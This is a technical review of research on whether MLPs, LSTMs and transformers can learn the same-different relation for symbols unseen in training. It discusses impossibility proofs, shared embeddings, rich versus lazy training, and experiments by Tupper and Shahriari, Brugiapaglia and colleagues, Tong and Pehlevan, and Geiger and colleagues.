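Tupper and Shahriari compared one-hot codes with random strings of 26 bits. The random strings raised the scores of YY and ZZ above 0.5, but YZ and ZY scored just as high, so the networks still could not tell identical pairs from mixed ones. Extra layers again made no difference. This result is purely experimental, because random bit strings overlap a great deal and there is no proof that networks must fail with them.

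Brugiapaglia and colleagues then tested one-hot codes, random orthonormal codes, and codes with three randomly chosen active entries out of 26. In 2020 they trained the networks with Adam for 500 passes through the data, drawing new random codes for each run. No proof covers Adam on random orthonormal codes. The networks learned the training words almost perfectly, but with orthonormal codes their average scores did not discernibly differ between matching and mismatched words made of Y and Z. Any benefit from Adam's movement outside the span was too small to see in 40 runs.

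In 2021 Brugiapaglia and colleagues repeated the comparison with SGD. Orthonormal codes again did no better than one-hot codes, as the proof predicts. The researchers point out that their theorem assumes a differentiable loss, while the ReLU has a kink at 0. This gap is minor because training programs assign a fixed slope at the kink, and the step-by-step comparison of two runs also works with that slope.

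Networks trained on codes with three active entries partly succeeded under both SGD and Adam. On average they scored YY and ZZ higher than YZ and ZY, but the scores were not near the correct values of 1 and 0. With SGD, their average test loss was also consistently lower than with the other two codes. These averages don't show how often a single network got all four words right.

Two random letters in this code have about a 32% chance of sharing at least one active entry, so Y overlaps with seven or eight of the 24 training letters on average. Each entry has about a 5% chance of being inactive in all 24 training letters. A typical run therefore has one or two entries whose weights receive no gradient, like the weights for an unseen letter in a one-hot code.

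It is unclear why random strings of 26 bits failed when codes with three active entries partly succeeded. The strings have about 13 active entries per letter, but the experiments also differed in other ways. Tupper and Shahriari used tanh in the hidden layers and trained with at most 100 iterations of L-BFGS, while the later networks used ReLUs and trained with Adam or SGD. Separating these explanations would require testing both codes in the same set-up.

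### Experiments with handwritten digits

In another experiment, Brugiapaglia and colleagues used learned codes. They trained an image classifier on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and encoded each image as the classifier's ten output probabilities, one for each digit from 0 to 9. An MLP received the codes of two images and had to determine whether they showed the same digit.

The MLP's training set used ten images of each digit from 0 to 7, which gave 800 matching and 1,600 mismatched pairs. The test included pairs with 8s and 9s, which the classifier had been trained to recognise but the MLP had not been trained on. A perfect classifier would output a one-hot code, with probability 1 for the correct digit and 0 for the others. A poor classifier might give an 8 some probability of being a 3 or a 5, so the code for the 8 would overlap with those of digits in the MLP's training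 set.

To vary the overlap, Brugiapaglia and colleagues trained the classifier for either one pass through the data or 12, the number that gave the lowest test loss. In both cases, the MLPs, trained with Adam, were very good at judging whether two digits were the same on new images of 0 to 7. On 8s and 9s, they did better with the codes from the poorer classifier, trained for one pass. The best results came from MLPs with one hidden layer, which gave high average scores to 88 and 99. With the better classifier and three hidden layers, the scores for matching and mismatched pairs barely differed.

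This fits the theory, although the proof doesn't strictly apply. When the codes are nearly one-hot, swapping 8 and 9 in one slot is nearly a reordering of coordinates, which would only reorder Adam's updates. But the entries for 8 and 9 are rarely exactly 0 during training, and Adam can turn a tiny gradient into a step of normal size, so the weights for those entries may change considerably. Brugiapaglia and colleagues report similar results with SGD, which does not enlarge small gradients.

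The test of 88 was also easier than it sounds, because both slots held the same image of an 8 and so had identical codes. A high score doesn't show that the MLP would match two differently written 8s.

In another version, they trained the MLP on images from the classifier's own training set. After 97 passes, the classifier's codes for these images were very close to one-hot, and the MLP had even more difficulty extending the relation to 8s and 9s.

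## A shared embedding for every slot

Neural networks usually turn each symbol into a vector by looking it up in an embedding matrix, and they use the same matrix for every slot. Boix-Adserà and colleagues proved their theorem about MLPs without this step. Tong and Pehlevan (2024), in *MLPs Learn In-Context on Regression and Classification Tasks*, call this setup a "pathological input scheme". They show that the proof fails when the embedding is included, and they trained an MLP with an embedding that can detect whether two symbols match even if neither appeared in training.

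### Why the proof no longer applies

Write E for the embedding matrix, with one column per symbol, so that E_C is the vector for C. Write W₁ for the part of the MLP's first layer that reads slot 1 and W₂ for the part that reads slot 2. The totals that enter the first nonlinear function are then

W₁E_C + W₂E_C + b for CC

W₁E_C + W₂E_D + b for CD

With one-hot codes, the starting weights for "C in slot 1" and "C in slot 2" were independent random draws, so exchanging C and D in slot 2 alone did not change the distribution of the starting weights. With a shared embedding, both sets of weights depend on the same vector E_C. Exchanging C and D in slot 2 alone would now change that distribution, so the proof can no longer use this exchange.

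It can still exchange C and D in both slots at once, by swapping two columns of E. But this turns CC into DD and CD into DC, so it never turns CC into CD. Tong and Pehlevan prove that, for every template made of wildcards, a string that fits the template still fits it after any relabelling of the alphabet. The substitution map that produced the string, followed by the relabelling, is another map that sends different wildcards to different symbols, so the relabelled string has the same label.

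The remaining symmetry is harmless because a network that had learned the relation would have it too. It implies that a network's outputs for CC and DD have the same distribution over training runs, and so do its outputs for any two mismatched pairs of unseen symbols.

Tong and Pehlevan also consider reordering the entries of the vectors after the lookup. Since the entries are random real numbers, no two are equal, and no reordering turns E_C into E_D. They don't discuss rotations and reflections, under which SGD is also equivariant, but these don't make the proof work either. A rotation or reflection can turn E_C into E_D and leave the training symbols' vectors unchanged only if E_C and E_D have the same length and the same inner product with each of those vectors. Random vectors meet these conditions with probability 0.

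The slots must share an embedding, at least at the start of training. If each slot had its own random embedding matrix, one could swap two columns of the second matrix without touching the first, and the MLP would provably fail again. Two separate matrices that started as copies of each other would avoid this failure, because the gradient never changes the vectors of unseen symbols.

Sharing is not enough by itself, though. A one-hot code is already a shared embedding, with E fixed to the identity matrix. Any other fixed orthonormal code is also a shared embedding, and an MLP trained on it by SGD provably fails.

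The overlap between random vectors seems to explain their success better than Tong and Pehlevan's account does. Using a distinction from Geiger and colleagues, they argue that networks need codes that are not "featural". A code is featural if its individual entries stand for recognisable properties, as in a one-hot code. But SGD also fails on a random orthonormal code, which isn't featural but whose vectors don't overlap.

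### The same-different experiment

Training could still fail even without a proof that it must, so Tong and Pehlevan tested it on the same-different task. They used an MLP with a randomly initialised embedding layer and four hidden layers, all 256 units wide. They varied the alphabet size and ran each setting five times. In each run, they trained the network on half the symbols for 10,000 batches of 128 pairs, about half of them matching, and tested it on the remaining symbols.

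Accuracy on the held-out symbols rose with the size of the alphabet. The network was well above chance beyond about 512 symbols and nearly perfect beyond about 4,096. Only half of the symbols were in the training set, so these thresholds correspond to about 256 and 2,048 training symbols. A one-hot MLP without the embedding would average 50% on such a test, however large the alphabet.

The embeddings of the held-out symbols receive no gradient, so they are still the random vectors the network started with, shrunk if there is weight decay. In effect, the network is tested on whether it can tell if two random vectors are equal. Tong and Pehlevan later used random Gaussian vectors as the symbols in the same task, with a fixed set for training and new ones for the test.

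The network was trained on 1.28 million pairs whatever the size of the alphabet, so each pair came up less often when the alphabet was larger. About 640,000 of the training pairs were mismatched. With 256 training symbols there are 65,280 possible mismatched pairs, and each came up about ten times on average. With 2,048 symbols there are almost 4.2 million, so at most about 15% of them can have appeared in training. Memorising pairs works poorly when so few of them appear, which is one plausible reason why larger alphabets worked better.

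The span of the training symbols may also matter. With 256-entry embedding vectors, at least 256 training symbols are needed to span the whole space, and accuracy became clearly better than chance at about that number. This could be a coincidence, because the accuracy of richly trained MLPs hardly depended on vector length in the later experiments.

Weight decay can still shrink the vectors of unseen symbols until the network can't distinguish CC from CD. One way to avoid this is to spell new symbols with familiar tokens, as language models do with rare words. Lazić and colleagues tried this in a small preliminary study with transformers. The models did well on new symbols of the lengths they had trained on, but worse when a symbol was even one token longer. They also had trouble distinguishing similar symbols, such as those with the same beginning.

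### A condition that guarantees generalisation

Tong and Pehlevan also give a general condition under which a model must be right about new inputs. Let x be the list of numbers that enters the MLP after the lookup, f the trained network and f\* the correct labelling. Choose a tolerance ε and a smaller number δ < ε/3, and suppose that

- f and f\* are smooth, in the sense that neither changes by more than L times the distance between two inputs;
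- f fits the training data, so that |f(x) − f\*(x)| < δ for every training input x;
- the training data are dense, so that every new input x′ lies within δ/L of some training input x.

The error on x′ is then at most the sum of three gaps:

|f(x′) − f\*(x′)| ≤ |f(x′) − f(x)| + |f(x) − f\*(x)| + |f\*(x) − f\*(x′)| < 3δ < ε

The first and last gaps are below δ because x and x′ are close and both functions are smooth. The middle gap is below δ because the network fits its training data.

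The proposition is correct, but it can't explain the experiment, because the same-different task cannot meet all three conditions at once. Suppose C is unseen and the labels are 1 for "same" and 0 for "different". If the data are dense, CC lies within δ/L of some training pair, so the vector for C lies within δ/L of the vector for some training symbol, say A. Then AA and AC are within δ/L of each other. Smoothness requires their correct labels to differ by less than δ, but the labels are 1 and 0. So δ would have to be greater than 1 and ε greater than 3, which is too loose a guarantee to be useful for labels of 0 and 1.

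Dropping mixed pairs such as AC from the task would remove the contradiction. But a smooth network that scores AA near 1 would still have to score AC near 1, treating C as a slightly noisy version of A. That is a reasonable account of how a network handles noisy versions of familiar symbols, but it doesn't cover a new symbol that the network must distinguish from all the old ones.

Tong and Pehlevan note that the condition also requires an amount of data that, in the worst case, grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions. Halving the permitted distance in n dimensions multiplies the number of training inputs needed by about 2ⁿ. For two vectors of 256 entries, n = 512, and 2⁵¹² is about 10¹⁵⁴. Tong and Pehlevan suggest that this data requirement may be part of the reason networks struggle with relations between images.

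They present the condition as a coarse upper bound and expect assumptions specific to MLPs to lower it considerably. Their own experiment supports this, since a few thousand symbols were enough. Random unit vectors in 256 dimensions are typically about 1.4 apart, so a held-out symbol is not close to any training symbol. The network must therefore have learned something about pairs of vectors that holds far from the training examples.

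### The claim that recurrent networks also fail

A theorem by Brugiapaglia and colleagues seems to rule this result out. Their Theorem 5 is about recurrent networks, which apply the same input weights C to each letter of a word. For a word with letters u and v, the output has the form

f(B, Cu, Cv)

where B stands for all the other weights. An MLP with a shared embedding also has this form, with C as the embedding matrix. The theorem says that if a network of this kind trains by SGD on words without Y and Z, with one-hot codes and no weight decay on C, its scores for YY and YZ have the same distribution. Tong and Pehlevan's network could then not have done better than chance, unless their choice of optimiser made the difference.

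The proof follows the weights through training, as the proof for ordinary MLPs does. Let S be the matrix that swaps Y and Z. Brugiapaglia and colleagues show by induction that C and CS have the same distribution after every step. This holds for one-hot codes because S only swaps two columns of C that training never changes.

The mistake is in the last line, which goes from the score for (Cu, Cv) to the score for (Cu, CSv). Because C and CS have the same distribution, the proof can replace C with CS everywhere, which turns the pair (Cy, Cy) into (Cz, Cz), where y and z are the codes for Y and Z. Instead, it replaces C only in the second position and gets (Cy, Cz). Each entry has the right distribution on its own, but the pair does not. Similarly, two records of the same coin toss always agree, but two separate tosses agree only half the time.

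A simple network shows that the theorem is false as stated. Let the output be the squared distance between the two vectors:

f = ‖Cu − Cv‖²

This function is differentiable, as the theorem requires. Before any training, the output for YY is 0, whatever C is. The output for YZ is the squared distance between two independent random columns, which is positive with probability 1. If C has 32 rows and its entries have variance 0.0025, the variance that Brugiapaglia and colleagues used in their experiments, the output for YZ averages 2 · 32 · 0.0025 = 0.16. Training doesn't change either output, because the columns for Y and Z receive no gradient, so the two distributions differ after any number of steps.

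The theorem covers every differentiable f, including those that an MLP could learn to approximate. It is therefore not limited to networks like this one, which has a comparison built in and so can unsurprisingly tell YY from YZ.

The paper is also inconsistent about random orthonormal codes. Brugiapaglia and colleagues write in the theory section that Theorem 5 covers these codes, but in the experiments section that it doesn't. The theory section is correct on this point, because the reflection that swaps two orthonormal vectors meets the theorem's conditions, but the squared-distance network is a counterexample for these codes too. They revised the paper several times up to March 2022, and the counterexample applies to any version that states the theorem in this form.

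Their general theorem, which D'Inverno and colleagues later restated for random learners, is unaffected. The error is in the claim that recurrent networks have the symmetry the theorem requires.

### The LSTM experiment

Brugiapaglia and colleagues backed their theorem with an experiment on LSTMs, recurrent networks with gates that control what they store from one step to the next. They used the same 24 matching and 48 mismatched words as for their MLPs, and again left out Y and Z. The networks had one to three layers of 32 units. The researchers trained them with Adam for 1,000 passes through the data, using 75% dropout, which randomly switches off three quarters of the units at each training step.

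With one-hot and random orthonormal codes, the LSTMs showed no sign, in average scores over 40 runs, that they could tell matching from mismatched words made of Y and Z. With codes of three active entries they partly succeeded, but the difference in scores was much smaller than for MLPs. Extra layers seemed to hurt, since only one-layer LSTMs had a consistently lower test loss with these codes than with the other two.

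Theorem 5 would explain this result, but a shortage of training letters would explain it equally well. Training on 24 letters corresponds to an alphabet of 48 in Tong and Pehlevan's design, and their MLP needed more than ten times as many symbols to perform well above chance. The heavy dropout may have made learning even harder. Training the same LSTMs on a few thousand symbols would separate the two explanations. If they still failed, the cause would have to be LSTMs themselves or how they train, because the theorem gives no reason to expect failure in that case.

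### Does an MLP with a shared embedding still count as an MLP?

Most people who build networks would still call a network with a shared embedding an MLP. Looking up vectors in a table has been standard practice since at least Word2vec, a 2013 method for learning word vectors, and everything after the lookup is an ordinary fully connected network. On this view, Theorem I.2 is correct but applies to a set-up that hardly anyone uses, and Marcus was wrong about MLPs as people train them in practice.

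Tong and Pehlevan add that the comparison with transformers was uneven, because Boix-Adserà and colleagues gave their transformer an embedding and their MLP none. The complaint is fair, but an embedding would not have saved the MLP in the setting of the transformer proof. That proof trains only the last layer and lets the width of the embedding go to infinity. For an MLP in the same setting, the similarity of two words uv and u′v′ depends on

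(E_u · E_u′ + E_v · E_v′) / d

where d is the length of the embedding vectors. As d grows, E_u · E_u′ / d approaches 1 if u and u′ are the same symbol and 0 if they are different. The similarity then depends only on the number of slots in which the two words agree, just as it does with one-hot codes, and the network gives CC and CD the same score. So the contrast between the two architectures survives in that limit. The success of Tong and Pehlevan's MLP must come from its finite width, from rich training, or from both.

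On the other reading, the embedding supplies part of what Marcus said was missing. He objected to networks in which learning about one input unit has no effect on the others. A shared embedding connects the units for "C in slot 1" and "C in slot 2" before training begins, a connection the network could not have learned from any amount of one-hot data. It is also a form of convolution, with a filter one symbol wide that moves along the word. Tupper and Shahriari had already named this kind of weight sharing as a remedy in 2016. They argued informally that a learner must either check for identity explicitly or "somehow enforce a similar treatment of those two letters".

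Li and Webb found that transformers could represent a pattern abstractly without sharing weights between positions, but every token in their task had occurred in training. They trained the models on pattern completion with a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens, and in one version they removed the weight sharing. To test whether a model represented the pattern abstractly, they altered its internal activity at one token as if the example had followed the other pattern. The answer changed to match in 100% of cases, with or without shared weights. These models had the chance to learn about each token in each position. A model has no such chance with an unseen symbol, so some link between the slots has to exist from the start.

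The second reading is closer to the truth, though the shared embedding only guarantees that a symbol has the same vector in both slots. It doesn't compare the vectors. If it did, Tong and Pehlevan's network would have succeeded with small alphabets as well. The network had to learn the comparison in training, and Marcus's argument gave no reason to expect that it could. It needed much less from its designers than the ready-made "same" signal Marcus had found in Seidenberg and Elman's model.

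## How MLPs come to represent sameness

Tong and Pehlevan's 2024 experiment showed that an MLP can learn to compare symbols it has never seen, but did not explain how it does so. In their 2025 paper, they simplified the task and worked out which weights solve it, when training produces those weights, and how many symbols that requires.

Each symbol is a vector of d independent Gaussian draws with variance 1/d, so its length is close to 1. Before training, the researchers draw L symbols and build all the training pairs from them, half matching and half mismatched. For the test, they draw new symbols for every pair. They note that this setup is the same as giving one-hot symbols a shared embedding that stays fixed during training.

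The network joins the vectors z and z′ into one input x and passes it through a single hidden layer of m ReLU units without biases:

f(x) = [a₁φ(w₁·x) + … + aₘφ(wₘ·x)] / (γ√d)

Here wᵢ is the vector of weights into hidden unit i, aᵢ is the unit's output weight, and a positive total means "same". The network has 1,024 to 4,096 hidden units, starts from Gaussian weights and trains with plain SGD on the cross-entropy loss. This setup fits the conditions of the impossibility proof, and only the symbol codes differ from those on which an MLP provably fails.

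### Rich and lazy training

The number γ controls how much the hidden features change. Tong and Pehlevan multiply the step size by γ². The gradient contains a factor of 1/γ, so each step moves the weights by an amount proportional to γ² · 1/γ = γ. The output's sensitivity to the weights is proportional to 1/γ, so the output changes at about the same speed whatever γ is. With γ = 1, the network has to move its weights a long way to fit the labels, which makes training rich. With γ = 10⁻⁵, tiny changes are enough, so training is lazy and the hidden features stay almost as they were at the start.

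*On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (2018), which introduced the name, defines a lazy network as one that behaves like its linear approximation around the starting weights θ₀:

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

Training then adjusts only how much each fixed feature in ∇f(x; θ₀) contributes. In an example from that paper, a two-layer ReLU network became lazy when its starting weights were large, and it generalised worse on inputs with 100 dimensions. Very wide networks often train lazily, but *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks* (2023) stresses that width alone does not make training lazy.

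A single scale from lazy to rich is a simplification, and *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy* (Chou, Le and colleagues, 2025) argues that it hides several kinds of feature learning. On the same-different task, though, changing γ alone produces two very different results.

### A solution with four hidden units

Let u be a vector of d ones. Tong and Pehlevan's hand-made network has two hidden units with weights (u; u) and (−u; −u), where the semicolon separates slot 1 from slot 2. These units have parallel halves and an output weight of 1. The other two have antiparallel halves, (u; −u) and (−u; u), and an output weight of −ρ. If p is the sum of the entries of z and q is the sum of the entries of z′, each pair of ReLUs adds up to an absolute value, and

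f = |p + q| − ρ|p − q|

For identical symbols p = q, so the antiparallel units cancel and f = 2|p|. This is positive for any ρ.

For different symbols, p and q are independent Gaussian numbers with variance 1. It follows that p + q and p − q are also independent of each other, with equal variances. Plotted on a graph, the point (|p − q|, |p + q|) therefore lies in a random direction, with every angle from 0 to π/2 equally likely. The output is negative when the angle is below arctan ρ, so

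P(correct on a different pair) = (2/π) arctan ρ

This is 0.5 for ρ = 1, about 0.94 for ρ = 10 and 0.994 for ρ = 100. With ρ = 10, sums of 0.8 and −0.3 give 0.5 − 11 = −10.5, so the network correctly classifies the two symbols as different. Sums of 0.8 and 0.7 give 1.5 − 1 = 0.5, so it wrongly classifies two different symbols as the same.

These mistakes happen because the four units reduce each symbol to one number. A wider network can replace u with many other vectors and compare the symbols along all of them.

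### Why training favours these weights

The calculation proves that good weights exist. To argue that training leads to them, Tong and Pehlevan proved a theorem about a simpler network. It squares each unit's total instead of applying a ReLU, every weight vector has length 1, and the output weights are fixed at +1 for half the units and −1 for the rest. The network's average margin is its mean output over the training pairs, with the output's sign reversed for mismatched pairs. As the numbers of training pairs and symbols go to infinity, the weights that maximize this margin have a simple form. Each unit's weights for the two symbols are parallel if its output weight is positive and antiparallel if it is negative.

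Tong and Pehlevan's proof uses the eigenvectors of a matrix, but a short calculation gives the same result. Split a unit's weights into a half v₁ for slot 1 and a half v₂ for slot 2. The average of its squared total is

‖v₁ + v₂‖² / d on matching pairs

(‖v₁‖² + ‖v₂‖²) / d on mismatched pairs

The difference is 2v₁·v₂ / d. For weights of fixed total length, a positive unit contributes most to the margin when v₁ = v₂, which maximizes v₁·v₂, and a negative unit contributes most when v₁ = −v₂.

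With squares, it is also easy to see what the two kinds of unit compute together. For any direction v,

(v·(z + z′))² − (v·(z − z′))² = 4(v·z)(v·z′)

One parallel and one antiparallel unit together thus multiply the components of the two symbols along v. Many such pairs, in evenly spread directions, add up to a multiple of the inner product z·z′, which is about 1 for identical symbols and near 0 for different ones. An MLP can therefore learn to approximate an inner product, at least on the same-different task. This may help to explain why Li and Webb later found the same signatures of symbolic mechanisms in MLPs as in transformers, which compute inner products directly in their attention layers. Li and Webb concluded that built-in inner products may make training more efficient but are not necessary if the data are diverse enough.

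The theorem does not prove that SGD reaches the best weights, and it does not cover ReLUs. It also uses the average margin, whereas earlier theoretical work suggests that rich training of a classifier often maximises the smallest margin in the training set. Its fixed output weights are another problem, because they correspond to ρ = 1. The inner product of two different random symbols is as likely to be slightly positive as slightly negative, so a network that computed only this inner product would get every matching pair right and half of the mismatched ones wrong. The antiparallel units therefore have to contribute more to the output than the parallel ones, and the theorem does not explain why they would.

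### Following one unit through training

To fill these gaps, Tong and Pehlevan built a simplified model of rich training, which they call heuristic. If the starting weights are small, each half of a unit's weights soon becomes close to a mixture of the training symbols. The coefficients of these mixtures, one for each symbol in each slot, then describe the unit. In the model, when a training pair switches the unit on, the coefficients of the pair's two symbols each rise by 1 if the label agrees with the sign of the unit's output weight and fall by 1 if it does not. When the unit is off, its coefficients stay the same.

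In a positive unit, the pair AA adds 1 to the symbol A's coefficient in each slot, while AB subtracts 1 from A's coefficient in slot 1. One third of the training pairs that contain A are AA and the rest are mismatched, so the sum of A's two coefficients rises by 2 a third of the time and falls by 1 otherwise. These changes balance at first, until chance pushes the sum up or down. If the sum drops below 0, AA no longer activates the unit, and the sum can never rise again. If the sum stays positive, it tends to grow. In both cases the two coefficients end up roughly equal, so the unit's halves are parallel.

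In a negative unit, the matching pair AA lowers both of A's coefficients, and mismatched pairs containing A raise one of them, so the sum of the two keeps returning towards 0. But the larger coefficient gets most of the increases, because a pair with A in that slot is more likely to switch the unit on. Over time one coefficient becomes strongly positive and the other strongly negative, and the two halves of the unit's weight vector become antiparallel.

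This argument assumes that when two symbols pull a unit in opposite directions, an update happens about half the time. In 100 simulations of the simplified process with 16 symbols, the average update rate was 0.51 for positive units and 0.50 for negative ones.

The model also gives the antiparallel units larger output weights, because matching pairs barely activate these units and so do little to limit the growth of those weights. A rough estimate puts the ratio ρ at 2. In ten trained networks with 32 training symbols, Tong and Pehlevan measured 1.56. With only two training symbols the ratio was 0.99, so those networks had the right kind of units but no extra weight towards "different".

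### How many symbols rich training needs

On a new mismatched pair, the output has the same sign as c⁺ − ρc⁻, where c⁺ and c⁻ are the total activities of the positive and negative units. Tong and Pehlevan treat each total as a sum of N = L(L − 1) independent terms, each distributed like the absolute value of a Gaussian number. The average gap between ρc⁻ and c⁺ grows in proportion to N, but the random spread grows only as √N, so the answer becomes more reliable as L increases. The central limit theorem then gives

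P(correct on a different pair) ≈ Φ(√(2N(ρ − 1)² / ((π − 2)(ρ² + 1))))

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard Gaussian number is below t. If the network gets all matching pairs right and ρ is 1.5, the overall accuracy is

½ + ½ Φ(√(2(L² − L) / (13(π − 2))))

| Training symbols L | Accuracy on mismatched pairs | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (with ρ = 1) | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
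| 4 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| 5 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| 10 | above 0.999 | above 0.999 |

The dimension d does not appear because it does not affect the sign of the output. Longer vectors overlap less, but this shrinks every term by the same factor.

The formula combines a measured value for ρ with Tong and Pehlevan's informed guess at the number of independent terms, so it is not a theorem. The guess cannot be literally right for a network with fixed weights, because a new pair affects such a network almost entirely through its overlaps with the training symbols. For L = 10 there are 20 of these overlaps, while N is 90.

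The simulations are therefore the main reason to believe the formula, and their results fit it closely. Over six runs per setting, richly trained networks passed 90% accuracy with three training symbols, and their accuracy did not change with d. Their weights had become parallel or antiparallel, with the negative output weights generally larger. The fit also held for γ above 1. These accuracies are slightly inflated because Tong and Pehlevan report the best test result from each network's training history.

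Three to five symbols is far fewer than the 256 or so that the 2024 network needed to do clearly better than chance. The networks that Brugiapaglia and colleagues trained on 24 letters with overlapping codes only partly succeeded. Lazier training might explain some of the difference, but the older networks also differed in depth, in their codes or in the number of training pairs. Finding out would require varying γ in the older set-ups.

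### What lazy training can still do

A lazy network cannot form parallel and antiparallel weights, but it can exploit a statistical difference between matching and mismatched pairs. Like any kernel method, it scores a new pair by adding up its similarities to the training pairs, each multiplied by a coefficient. For an infinitely wide ReLU network and inputs scaled to length 1, the similarity K depends only on the inner product u of the two inputs. When u is small,

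K ≈ 1/(2π) + u/2 + 3u²/(4π)

The average of u is 0 for new symbols, so the useful information is in u². For a new matching pair, u² averages 1/d against a matching training pair and 1/(2d) against a mismatched one. For a new mismatched pair, it averages 1/(2d) against both. This difference of order 1/d is the signal. Its sum over L symbols grows as L/d, while the random variation grows as √L, so the signal stands out once L is large compared with d².

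Tong and Pehlevan turned this into an upper bound on the test error that shrinks like exp(−L/d²), apart from constants, where L is the number of training symbols. When d doubles, the same guarantee requires four times as many symbols. The d² scaling describes the worst case, but their simulations showed roughly the same scaling, and lazy networks often needed hundreds or thousands of symbols.

To prove the bound, Tong and Pehlevan choose the coefficients by hand and argue that a trained network, which is free to use the same ones, must do at least as well. That doesn't follow, because training minimises the loss on the training pairs, not the error on new symbols. So the bound shows what a lazy network could do, but not that training will make it do that.

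Their example coefficients, 1 for matching training pairs and −1.1 for mismatched ones, also stop working once d exceeds 6. For every two training pairs, one of each kind, the constant 1/(2π) in K lowers the score of a new matching pair by about 0.016, while the useful signal raises it by only 0.107/d. Replacing −1.1 with −(1 + 0.4/d) fixes this step and keeps the form of the bound.

Lazy learning copes better with some other relations. Cheng and Lippl (2026), in *A mathematical theory of balancing relational generalization and memorization*, studied kernel methods that learn A > B and B > C and then have to infer A > C. The items have orthogonal codes, and all of them occur in training. On untrained pairs, the output is simply the difference between two learned ranks, one per item, which gives the right order unless the training data contain exceptions that upset the ranks. Sameness cannot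 work this way. If the output were r(first symbol) + s(second symbol), then

f(AA) + f(BB) = f(AB) + f(BA)

and the network could not give both matching pairs a positive score and both mismatched pairs a negative one. It has to respond to the combination of the two symbols. With orthogonal codes, the part of a kernel method that does this acts as a lookup table for the training pairs.

Tong and Pehlevan call the rich outcome "conceptual" and the lazy one "perceptual", terms from animal research. They speculate that pigeons, which need long training on same-different tasks, may resemble lazy networks. Researchers have no settled way to measure richness in a living brain, so the idea is hard to test.

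### Noisy symbols

Another version of the task adds separate Gaussian noise, with variance σ²/d per entry, to each copy of a symbol. Two copies of the same symbol are then never identical, so the network has to detect whether the underlying symbols match.

Tong and Pehlevan compared their networks with two ideal classifiers. One assumes that every symbol is a new random draw, and the other that every symbol comes from the training set. Their formula for the classifier that expects new symbols can be rearranged into a simple rule, which is to answer "same" when

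‖z₁ + z₂‖² / (2 + σ²) − ‖z₁ − z₂‖² / σ² + C > 0

where z₁ and z₂ are the noisy vectors and C depends only on σ². Parallel units respond to z₁ + z₂ and antiparallel units to z₁ − z₂, so this is the kind of comparison that rich training produces without noise. The difference term has (2 + σ²)/σ² times the weight of the sum term, which is 21 times for σ² = 0.1 and 3 times for σ² = 1.

With d = 64 and enough training symbols, richly trained networks matched this classifier's accuracy at every noise level tested, so they were not just treating new symbols as noisy versions of old ones. Lazier networks mostly levelled off at a lower accuracy, though at higher noise levels they still beat the classifier that expects only training symbols.

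### Why a small overlap can be enough

These results seem to conflict with the proof that an MLP trained by SGD fails on orthonormal codes, because random vectors in many dimensions are almost orthogonal. With d = 512, the inner product of two symbols' random codes is typically about 0.04 in size, yet the network succeeds with these codes and fails when the inner products are exactly 0.

Tupper and Shahriari's symmetry argument does not cover random codes, in which Y and Z overlap differently with the training symbols. This exception does not explain why such slight overlaps should help. Tong and Pehlevan do not prove the explanation below, which is inferred from their equations.

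SGD changes the weights only within the span of the training symbols. A hidden unit's input from a new pair is therefore the sum of a learned part, which is the learned weights multiplied by the new symbols' small overlaps with the training symbols, and a random part from the initial weights. It matters which part is larger.

Suppose an antiparallel unit has learned the weight ω for A in slot 1 and −ω for A in slot 2. Let Y have an overlap of 0.05 with A, and let Z have an overlap of −0.03. The learned parts are

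0.05ω − 0.05ω = 0 for YY

0.05ω + 0.03ω = 0.08ω for YZ

With 1,024 hidden units, the random part is typically about 0.04 in size. If rich training has raised ω to 10, the learned part for YZ is 0.8, about 20 times as large as the random part, and the unit separates the two words. If ω is 0.1, the learned part is 0.008, about a fifth the size of the random part, so the random part dominates. With orthogonal codes the overlaps are 0, so the learned part is 0 however large ω becomes.

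The size of the overlaps matters little once the learned part of each total is much larger than the random part. The network has no biases, so halving all the overlaps halves the learned part of every total and does not change the sign of the output. This is also why d does not appear in the accuracy formula, which leaves out the starting weights. If the vectors became much longer and the learned weights did not grow to match, the overlaps would shrink as 1/√d until the random part outweighed the learned part. Accuracy should then fall towards chance, even in a network whose weights are perfectly parallel and antiparallel.

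On this account, a richly trained network relies on a small part of each new symbol. With ten training symbols and d = 512, on average only 2% of a new symbol's squared length lies in the span of the training symbols. One could test the explanation by removing that part from the test symbols and rescaling the remainders to a common length. They would then resemble the vectors that Brugiapaglia and colleagues built to defeat any code, and the network's average accuracy should fall to chance.

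## Harder relations and images

Deciding whether two vectors are equal is among the simplest relational tasks. Researchers have also trained networks to continue patterns, compare the results of two comparisons, find the odd point in a group and match shapes in images. In many of these tasks, "unseen" means something weaker than a symbol that never occurred in training. In some, a network could also score well by using a cruder cue than the relation itself.

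### Equality between equalities

Geiger and colleagues trained networks with Adam on three tasks and always tested them on symbols absent from training. Each symbol was a vector of random numbers. The figures below come from the best of many settings, averaged over 20 runs, so they show what such networks can achieve, not what typical settings give.

| Task | Network | Training examples needed |
|---|---|---|
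| Same or different | MLP, one hidden layer | 1,000 or more for near-perfect accuracy |
| Producing ABA sequences | LSTM | Tens of thousands |
| Comparing two pairs | MLP, one hidden layer | Nearly 100,000 |
| Comparing two pairs | MLP, two hidden layers | More than 20,000 |
| Comparing two pairs | Equality network, reused | At most 2,000, after training on simple equality |

In the same-different task, each symbol was a vector with 10 entries, the MLP had 100 hidden units, and no training pair appeared twice. Besides equality, the MLP could use the length of the sum of the two vectors, which tends to be greater when they are identical. For Gaussian vectors with 10 entries, the best rule based on this length alone would be right about 78% of the time, so near-perfect accuracy requires something closer to a real comparison.

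Geiger and colleagues also tried pretraining the vectors. They gave each one up to ten random yes-or-no properties, trained a classifier to predict these properties, and let the training adjust the vectors. The equality network then learned faster, and ten properties helped the most. But it also succeeded with purely random vectors, so pretraining wasn't necessary.

Geiger and colleagues used an LSTM for the ABA task. They trained it on all 380 ABA sequences that 20 symbols allow and on no incorrect ones, which answers Marcus's complaint that some rival models had relied on information about which sequences were wrong. In the test, the network received a new symbol and had to produce any different symbol, then the first one again. They had the LSTM output a vector and took the nearest symbol as its answer, so that it could choose symbols that had never been answers in training.

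The LSTM succeeded, but its symbols were vectors with only two entries each. Twenty points cover a small region of a plane fairly well, so a new symbol often lies close to an old one. Copying is also smooth, unlike a same-different judgement, so similar inputs should give similar outputs. Interpolation between familiar symbols may therefore explain much of the ABA result. Pretraining the vectors made no clear difference here.

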